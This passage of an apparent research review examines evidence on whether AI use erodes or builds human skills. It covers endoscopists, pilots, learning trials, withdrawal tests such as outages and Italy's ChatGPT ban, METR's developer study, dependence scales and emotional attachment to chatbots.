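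A Japanese study is evidence against the idea that switching between working with and without AI lowers detection. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study involved 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved there. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that it came from a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

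AI may even improve skills that experts already have. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI for drafting. On a later task without the AI, the senior lawyers did better than lawyers in the control group.

These results don't support a general rule that professionals lose skills within months of starting to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after exposure to AI, the Polish one.

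### Pilots and accountants

Older forms of automation have been in use long enough to show their effects over many years. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours. The researchers graded the pilots as they flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. In some tasks, the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer and notice instrument failures without the usual warnings.

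Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and its guidance display off. Even so, the group flew well by hand. On arrival, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments, and their other errors were not significantly more common than on autopilot.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the computers usually did for them. None of them still practised the older method of navigation, although all had trained in it thoroughly. When they used it, they missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, and the average error in those five was 4,686 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. That fits the idea that people keep more of a skill if they actively follow what the machine is doing, but it doesn't prove it, because less able pilots may daydream more.

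In a 2018 study described by Scientific American, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues examined a group of accountants who had lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade. The system did not use AI. The accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Neither study tested people before the automation arrived or included a comparison group that had worked without it, so they can't show how much skill people lost because of it. But they do cover a longer period, which matters because people can forget how to do a task after a decade without performing it, and a three-month study would probably miss this. The pilots knew that the researchers were grading them, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

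### Telling lost skill from lower effort

On a day without AI, an endoscopist may miss an adenoma because he no longer recognises it or because he searched less carefully. The harm to the patient is the same, but a doctor who has lost the skill needs training, while one who has stopped looking carefully needs a reason to pay attention.

To distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, researchers could test doctors outside their daily work. They could show doctors recorded colonoscopies before AI is introduced and similar ones some months later, paying a bonus for each adenoma they spot. If the doctors' scores fell even though they were trying hard, they would have lost skill. If their scores held steady but they detected fewer adenomas in the clinic, they were probably making less effort there. Researchers would also need to give the same tests to doctors at centres without AI and track their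 clinic results over the same months, to account for changes in patients and workload.

Data from ordinary examinations would also help show whether doctors are failing to recognise adenomas they look straight at or are searching less. Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so a doctor who hurries the withdrawal searches less, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long it took.

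The speed of recovery can also help distinguish reduced effort from lost skill. Doctors can resume full effort on the first day after the AI is permanently removed, but they need practice to rebuild a lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues pooled all the examinations after the AI's removal, so their figures would not show a brief dip followed by a recovery. Tracking such a change would require many more procedures per doctor in the first weeks.

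### Practising without the AI

One safeguard is to have people work without the AI from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of AI-free work or simulation, and want hospitals to monitor performance with and without AI separately. Aviation has long had similar rules. Casner and colleagues report that pilots who fly on instruments may go no more than six months without flying, while those who fly by sight, without passengers, may go almost two years. The stricter limit applies to the more cognitively demanding kind of flying, which is consistent with what Mengelkoch's team found.

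Research on skill retention gives good reason to expect regular practice to help, but there is little evidence that it protects AI users. Mori told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling". In Casner and colleagues' simulator study, pilots who still practised flying by hand did not fly arrivals or approaches by hand significantly better than the other pilots, perhaps because the others had kept the skill too. The Polish doctors were already working without AI on many days, far more often than any refresher schedule would require, so if their drop was real, practice alone did not prevent it.

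The best timing for refresher training is also uncertain. In *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022) trained 40 Dutch soldiers to treat battlefield injuries and tested them on a mannequin immediately, two months and six months afterwards. Their performance had already dropped at two months, and at six months they made almost six critical errors per scenario. The researchers therefore recommend a refresher within two months of training, but they did not test whether one would have helped.

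They also point out that organisations usually test people straight after a refresher. Such a test can confirm that someone is fit to work, but an employer can only find out how much that person had forgotten by testing them before the refresher.

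## Learning and persistence when AI does part of the work

A trainee translator has little skill to lose, but if AI does her exercises, she may not get the practice she needs to become good. Researchers have studied this by letting some learners use AI and then testing all the learners without it.

### Why effort builds skill

When the trainee half remembers a phrase, she can try to recall its meaning before looking it up. This slows her down, but recalling something strengthens her memory of it. She also learns more when she rereads her draft, notices that a sentence is wrong and works out why. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, whose work Fan cites, call such obstacles desirable difficulties. They make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer.

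*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a student who multiplies with a calculator still has to plan the solution and judge the result, while one who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot can skip every step. Similarly, an assistant that supplies a finished translation removes the need to recall, check or correct anything.

Difficulty helps only learners who can overcome it. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Those who got only prompts to reflect revised their work 12.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who also got direct suggestions. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts alone.

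AI can also change a student's reasons for making an effort. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model a student who wants both to understand a subject and to hand in a good essay. Without AI, her learning has two sources:

knowledge gained = learning out of interest in the subject + learning in order to write a good essay

If AI writes the essay, the second source disappears, because her own reading and writing no longer improve what she hands in. A student who cares only about her grade then learns nothing, although she would have learned something before AI. But AI can also explain difficult passages, so she learns more from an hour of reading. In the model, she learns more overall if she gains more from the explanations than she loses by having AI write the essay.

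### Trials in which AI users learned less

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. While practising mathematics, some students used a chatbot like ChatGPT, others used a version of the same model that offered hints from teachers instead of answers, and a third group had only textbooks and notes. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

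Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group on practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems and not detectably lower on the exam.

The 17% is relative to a low average. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a 100-point exam by their figures. The tutor's result is also less encouraging than it first looks, because its users more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook.

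*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger gap among 52 software developers, most of them junior. They had to write two pieces of code with Trio, a Python library new to them, and one group could use an AI assistant that could write all of the code. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, describes the AI group's score as 17% lower in its summary, but the difference is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower.

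The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Developers without AI made more mistakes with Trio while they worked, and the researchers think fixing those mistakes made them better at finding faults. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and several spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in the US. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solution to each problem ready. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems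 to solve alone.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start, and the gap between the groups was 6 points instead of 17.

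### Giving up sooner

Participants faced no penalty for skipping a problem or answering it wrong, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lower persistence. People who had used the AI skipped more often in the first fraction experiment and in the reading experiment. In the second fraction experiment, the largest of the three, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In each experiment, the gap in skipping is about half the gap in solving. Skipping can therefore explain at most about half of the loss, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

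The researchers suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Ordinary effort may feel slow after a run of instant answers, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so people with more at stake, such as students in an exam, might keep trying.

### Trials in which AI users learned more

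Contractor and Reyes found that AI can help people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a short test without help, and the AI group scored 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) above the control group's average of 56.3%.

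A week later, the students took a surprise second test. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group's unaided essays that day were also somewhat better, with similar uncertainty.

Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke that test's rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating can't directly explain the lead a week later.

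Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, but the AI users spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many students would use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, used AI to coach people on work they did themselves. They asked 968 US adults to comfort an AI chat partner playing someone in trouble, for example after losing a job, in three four-minute conversations. Participants wrote their own replies. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos of a human coach, some had both and some had neither. Compared with having neither, the AI coach raised scores for empathic communication by 0.98 standard deviations,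 the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26.

The people who got no feedback on their mistakes held just as many practice conversations but hardly improved. Only 2.9% of them got better by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6% of those with the AI coach. Even with the coach, most people made no clear improvement.

A language model scored the conversations on the same six kinds of behaviour that the coach taught, so part of what participants learned may have been the marking scheme. But human judges also tended to prefer the conversations with higher scores, and participants rarely copied the coach's suggested sentences. The trial measured everything within one session, so we don't know whether anyone was better at comforting a friend a month later.

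The table gives these results in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. The results are only roughly comparable because the tests and participants differed so much.

| Learners | What the AI did | When they worked unaided | Difference from people without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students | Answered questions | After practice | −0.19 |
| Turkish students | Gave hints | After practice | −0.01 |
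| Software developers | Wrote or explained code | Minutes later | −0.74 |
| Adults, second fraction experiment | Gave answers or hints | At once | −0.20 |
| Adults, reading experiment | Gave answers or hints | At once | −0.42 |
| US undergraduates | Explained topics or wrote text | At once | +0.28 |
| US undergraduates | Explained topics or wrote text | A week later | +0.21 |
| Adults practising empathy | Commented on their replies | Same session | +0.98 |

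Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised trials in which students used AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised their scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated analysis of studies on learning mathematics with AI, has a higher average of 0.42. Fan notes that it also warns of substantial publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Both averages may therefore be too high. They also combine very different uses of AI, so a teacher can't use them to predict what will happen when her class uses a particular chatbot.

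### Direct answers and hints

In most of these trials, participants chose how to use the AI. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup later solved 65% of the problems without AI. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

The results of the remaining 12% of the group are a reason to doubt this evidence for hints. These people said they hadn't used the AI, and they solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also worked unaided. The most likely reason is that more able people felt less need for the AI. Differences in ability may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems.

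The other trials have the same weakness and fewer people in each group. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users by pattern of use into six groups of two to seven people. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the developers without AI, while four who relied on the AI to find and fix bugs averaged 24%. The Middlebury undergraduates who had the AI write for them handed in essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. This advantage was gone a week later, without AI, but only about six students were in this group.

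Experiments that assign the kind of help at random give stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, learners steered away from ready-made answers scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The methods included requiring students to take notes and giving them a set sequence of prompts to follow.

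The other two experiments found no such benefit. In the first, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't rise. In the second, programming students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT.

The designs that protect learning leave the learner something to work out, by giving her a hint or commenting on her attempt. Chess players have long trained against computer opponents, which also leaves them to find every move themselves. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

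AI companies now offer learning modes built on similar ideas. Fan found no public evaluation of their effect on learning by mid-2026, but Contractor and Reyes list a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone. Some classes used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and their pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than pupils with ordinary lessons. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial how much the learning mode itself contributed. Outside a classroom, a student who wants the answer can switch to an ordinary chatbot.

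### Missed learning or lost skill

Most of the negative trials show missed learning, although people often cite them as evidence that AI erodes skills. The developers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. The Turkish students were practising topics from that semester's course, and the textbook group got more practice at solving problems without AI. AI users in these trials could score below the control group and still know more than before the session.

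The second fraction experiment comes closest to showing a loss of skill, because it tested people at the start. Those who had asked for answers later scored 11 percentage points lower than on their pretest, while the control group scored 1 point higher. Lower effort is a better explanation for the drop than lost skill, because adults are unlikely to forget how to work with fractions in a quarter of an hour, and these people also skipped more problems.

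Missed learning also depends on what the person would have done without the AI. Trials ask the control group to practise, but a student at home might have given up on the exercise or never started it. She also may not need the skill later. A developer who will use the Trio library once can reasonably let an AI write the code, unless she is responsible for finding mistakes in it.

Most of the sessions were short, and the tests came soon afterwards. If difficult practice mainly helps people remember for longer, an immediate test may understate how much AI users missed out on. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. But a later test can also favour AI users. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues with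 69 young people learning to program. Those who had trained with AI did no better than the others on an immediate test, but scored somewhat higher on one task a week later.

Trainees at work may also be different, because they can learn from good examples over many weeks. In the patent-lawyer trial that Yao describes, senior lawyers showed an average gain on the later task without AI, but junior lawyers did not. More of these juniors scored either well or poorly than in the control group, which may mean that some of them learned from the AI, while for others it did the tasks they would have learned from. Customer-support workers, by contrast, kept some of the speed they had gained with an AI assistant even when it was down.

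### Usage data without learning outcomes

AI companies have records of far more people than any trial can recruit. Fan cites reports that classify about 57% of use as working with the AI and 43% as handing work over to it, based on more than 4 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% were direct, meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further discussion.

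These records don't show what anyone learned, because they contain no later test of whether each student can solve the problem alone. Trials include such tests, but they usually have between a few dozen and about a thousand participants.

Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap. Usage records mostly cover people using a stock of skill they already have, while trials mostly study people whose skills are still forming. Fan compared 670 US occupations and found that AI use was concentrated in those that require a degree. An employer who looks only at usage data may therefore see skilled staff getting more done without learning whether trainees are becoming skilled.

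### Two platforms that record both

The mathematics platform ALEKS is one of a few that record how people practise online and also test them. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million ALEKS records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders.

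The researchers then looked at college mathematics placement tests. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, that means about 53% did. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

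Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the explanation that best fits results in opposite directions. But the two results could have different causes. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will do better on word problems whether or not they learned less beforehand. Something else, such as weaker reading, could have lowered the supervised scores. The time records and the test results also come from different groups of students, and neither shows who used AI. (Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.)

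Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, and instead looked for a pattern that AI help would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice fitted this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or about 6% of the average gain.

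This link was weaker and not statistically significant among users who had reached two elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Among the newest entrants to one of these contests, those who had moved further towards the AI-like pattern even tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to support their practice.

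If that is right, the contests can't show that talented programmers don't miss out on learning, because those who learned too little would never have qualified. The pattern also may not be due to AI. Programmers solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better, and the shift towards this pattern did not closely follow the release of any AI tool.

To close the gap, Fan proposes following students who agree to share their AI conversations from ordinary coursework. Researchers would compare the conversations with the same students' scores on tests taken without AI, and would randomly assign some students to receive answers and others hints or feedback. The effects of everyday use are probably smaller than those in trials, so Fan expects such a study to need thousands of students.

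## What happens when the AI is taken away

If the translator's AI system stops working on a Monday with three texts due by Friday, what she delivers is better evidence of her dependence than her hours of use or her own opinion of it. A withdrawal test, which is a planned or accidental period without the AI, lets researchers observe directly how much worse off she is. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, argues that nobody can establish lasting harm to people's thinking without evidence of how they manage once the tool is gone.

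AI is harder to take away from people who have organised their work around it than from students who have just finished a practice session, and the effects of removing it are harder to interpret.

### What the loss consists of

Say the translator produced 100 pages a month before she started using AI, and produces 150 a month with it a year later. Then she loses access, and her output drops to 85. Her withdrawal loss is 65 pages, which splits into two parts as before:

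150 − 85 = (150 − 100) + (100 − 85) = 50 + 15

Of the 65 pages she loses, 50 are a forgone gain, which she would lose even if she could still translate as well as before. Only the other 15 can be due to skill erosion. The 43% fall in her output without the AI therefore mostly reflects how useful the AI was.

Even the 15-page drop may have little to do with skill. During her year with the AI, she may have let her dictionary subscriptions lapse, stopped updating her glossary and lost touch with the colleague she used to call about legal terms. She can fix all this without relearning how to translate. If she is back to 97 pages after a few weeks, she has recovered 12 of the 15 pages, and at most 3 reflect a lasting loss of skill.

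A quick recovery doesn't prove that the 12 missing pages were due only to disrupted workflow, because people may also relearn lost skills quickly once they practise again. To distinguish disruption from skill loss, a researcher could restore her old reference tools and give her a standard text on the first day without AI. If she did as well on it as she had a year earlier, the missing pages would be due to disruption.

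The length of the test also affects the result. If the AI is down for an hour, the translator can answer her email and wait. If it is down for a week, she has to work without it but has little reason to reorganise her work. Only a longer absence gives her time to adapt and shows what she has permanently lost.

### Four days without language models

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. Their results cover ten frequent users: six students, a junior developer, an English teacher, a DJ and a content creator. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they wrote a diary entry about what they had wanted to ask and how they would manage instead.

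Participants found web searches laborious and often underestimated how long a task would take. The teacher worked overtime or rearranged her schedule. A graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Some were reluctant to ask other people for help, and one feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. But two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. Participants also said that without AI they understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own.

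All ten said that using language models had held back their skills, and the developer described himself as unable to catch a bug. Oh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their work to a tool that was always there, and warn against reading them as skill degradation. One student said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could, so her difficulty reflects a skill she never learned rather than one she lost.

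The study did not measure output, so we can't calculate a withdrawal loss from it. The researchers also picked people who already used AI heavily and knew they would have it back within days. One participant put off tasks until the study was over. That makes the four days look worse than they were, since she only delayed the work, but it also means she never had to find out whether she could do it alone.

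### Outages at a customer-support firm

An outage takes AI away from people who did not volunteer to work without it and had no time to prepare. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used outages to test whether customer-support workers had learned anything from an AI assistant. The data cover 5,172 workers who answered questions about business software by text chat. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average when they had the assistant.

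The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could take. During the largest outages, workers got no suggestions, but their chats were still about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. When it was running, their chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before they had it.

By this measure, the workers had no withdrawal loss, and their unaided speed had improved. Workers were not much faster during an outage one month after they got the assistant, but they were after three months. The improvement appeared only among those who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers learned by trying an unfamiliar approach and seeing how the customer reacted.

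Workers appeared to be faster with the assistant off than on, which is odd and may not be a real difference. Large outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on outage days. Shorter chats also aren't necessarily better, and the researchers couldn't check whether quality held up because they didn't know whether the worker had solved the problem in each chat.

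Even on a normal day, this assistant gave no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so workers regularly practised without them. A system that handled every chat by itself would give workers no such practice and no chance to see how customers respond to their own choices.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban late that month. Two economists used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare software developers in Italy with developers in neighbouring countries who still had access.

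*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the pair's first analysis of Italy's ChatGPT ban, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. That figure measured only how often developers who belonged to an organisation released new versions of their software. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

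Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers. The new study found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days of the ban. Users with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two of those days. There was weak evidence that users with older accounts closed fewer issues (reported bugs or requests).

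Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners might do better without ChatGPT because they waste time on faulty code that they can't recognise as faulty. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. The finding is about a chatbot from early 2023, so it is a poor guide to what developers would lose today.

The ban was also a weak test of withdrawal. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for virtual private networks, which can get around a ban by hiding a user's location, jumped in Italy. Many developers in the data may never have used ChatGPT, which would hide a large effect on those who had. The alternatives gave developers bargaining power with any one supplier, but they also meant that the ban couldn't show how much developers depended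 on AI in general. Researchers would have to remove all AI tools to measure that.

### Developers who would not work without AI

By the second half of 2025, researchers had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier measured how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers, and it began a new experiment that August (METR, 2026). The 57 participants listed tasks they intended to do on their own software projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

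More developers than before declined to join the experiment because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of it for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR expects AI to look less useful than it is when developers withhold tasks they don't want to do without it. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours without AI. With AI, six take 9 hours each and the other four take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If she withholds the four tasks she would hate to do by hand, the researchers see only the other six and measure a saving of 10%.

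In METR's study from the first half of 2025, AI made developers 19% slower. In the raw results of its later study, ten developers from the earlier study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4% faster. Both of these later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably speeds up developers more than it used to, but that the new data are only very weak evidence of how much.

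Refusal distorts withdrawal tests in the same way. If the people who would lose most refuse to take part, the measured average loss will be too small. The Korean diary study may have had this problem on a small scale, since one participant said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due.

Refusing to work without AI is a sign of preference or dependence, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Someone who expects a task to take 20 hours still expects to be able to do it. Another developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which is tiresome but doesn't mean the person has forgotten how to walk. But a developer who could no longer program would also refuse, so refusal doesn't rule out skill loss either.

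Pay may also have affected who refused. METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, and believes this contributed to the problem. Some people who would not give up AI for $50 an hour might have done so for $150. Researchers could measure dependence by finding out how much they must pay someone to work without AI for a week. That amount would reflect dislike and inconvenience as well as lost output, so they would still need a separate test of skill.

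METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't hold any back. Or it could have each developer use AI for every task or for none. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

### Asking people how dependent they are

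A questionnaire avoids these problems because nobody has to stop using AI. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) tested one of the most carefully developed, LLM-D12, on 526 people in the UK. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six concern instrumental dependency, such as feeling uneasy about making decisions without the model, and six concern relationship dependency, such as treating it as a companion. Each half gives a score from 6 to 36.

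The two halves of the scale are related but distinct. A model with two kinds of dependency fitted the answers much better than one that treated all 12 statements as measures of one thing. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found that people who used language models several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than those who used them less than daily, but no higher on relationship dependency. The scale does not diagnose addiction. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), it leaves out relapse and total loss of control, which clinical tools require.

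People answer LLM-D12 consistently, but Yankouskaya and colleagues did not take the AI away to test whether scores predict what happens without it. They compared the scores with other self-reports, such as internet habits and trust in the model. One of the 26 statements in their first draft was about performing just as well without the model, which comes close to asking about withdrawal loss. They dropped it because people's answers did not rise steadily with their answers to the other statements. The wording may be the reason, since all seven statements that failed this check were worded so that agreeing meant being less dependent.

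Even a well-worded question might not help much, because Oh and colleagues' participants misjudged how long their work would take without AI and only discovered this by trying. They had been recruited using the instrumental half of LLM-D12, and their scores did not closely match how often they used language models. The content creator had the lowest score, 16, although she used them more than 20 times a day, while the English teacher scored 26 with 6 to 10 uses a day. A useful next step would be to give people the questionnaire, remove their AI for a few weeks and see whether those with high scores lose more output.

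Other scales do not always match how people see themselves either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of the 290 young adults said they were dependent on chatbots but did not score as dependent on existing measures. How dependent they felt correlated more closely with how often they used chatbots (0.53). One reason may be that some of these measures include signs of addiction, such as hiding one's use or losing sleep, which dependence need not involve.

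### Emotional dependence

People who have become attached to an AI system can also feel distress when they lose it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) lists distress at separation as one sign of attachment and requires researchers to record it during an actual interruption instead of asking people to imagine one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest trial so far. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Each person was randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or politics with one of five versions of the AI, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers created these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed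 emotions and behaved as if they wanted a friendship.

Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. People with the warm versions averaged 6 points more on a 100-point scale than people with the cold ones. They also rated the AI 11 points more engaging after the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness when conversations ended increased, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

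Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. The warm versions led to about one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of a cold version, and about one for every 11 who also discussed personal matters. But sadness in the final week is not necessarily a sign of dependence, since people can also be sad on the last day of an evening class and be fine a week later.

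The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, between leaving at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9), so here self-report matched behaviour. Politeness may explain some of the goodbyes, though the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once. Overall, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

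People who talked with a warm AI for a month showed no detectable difference in loneliness, social contact, mood or general wellbeing from people who talked with a cold one. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the people who discussed personal matters did no worse than people who had talked to the AI once, so the researchers think they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

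Most people in other trials did not become strongly attached. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. After the first week, their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used it longer each day ended up more dependent and lonelier, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

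Long-term effects may depend on what people want from the AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some participants used AI daily for social and emotional conversations. Those participants had grown more attached to the AI but had not reported becoming more dependent on it. A year later, people who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, reported more problematic use, meaning use that they struggled to control and that interfered with their lives. This was mostly because they used AI to manage their feelings, and much less because they used it often. Emotional use accounted for almost all of the link even among people who had wanted practical help. The paper suggests watching for a drift towards emotional use, but it measured harm by questionnaire,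 and nobody in the follow-up had to go without AI.

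## Handing judgements and decisions to an AI

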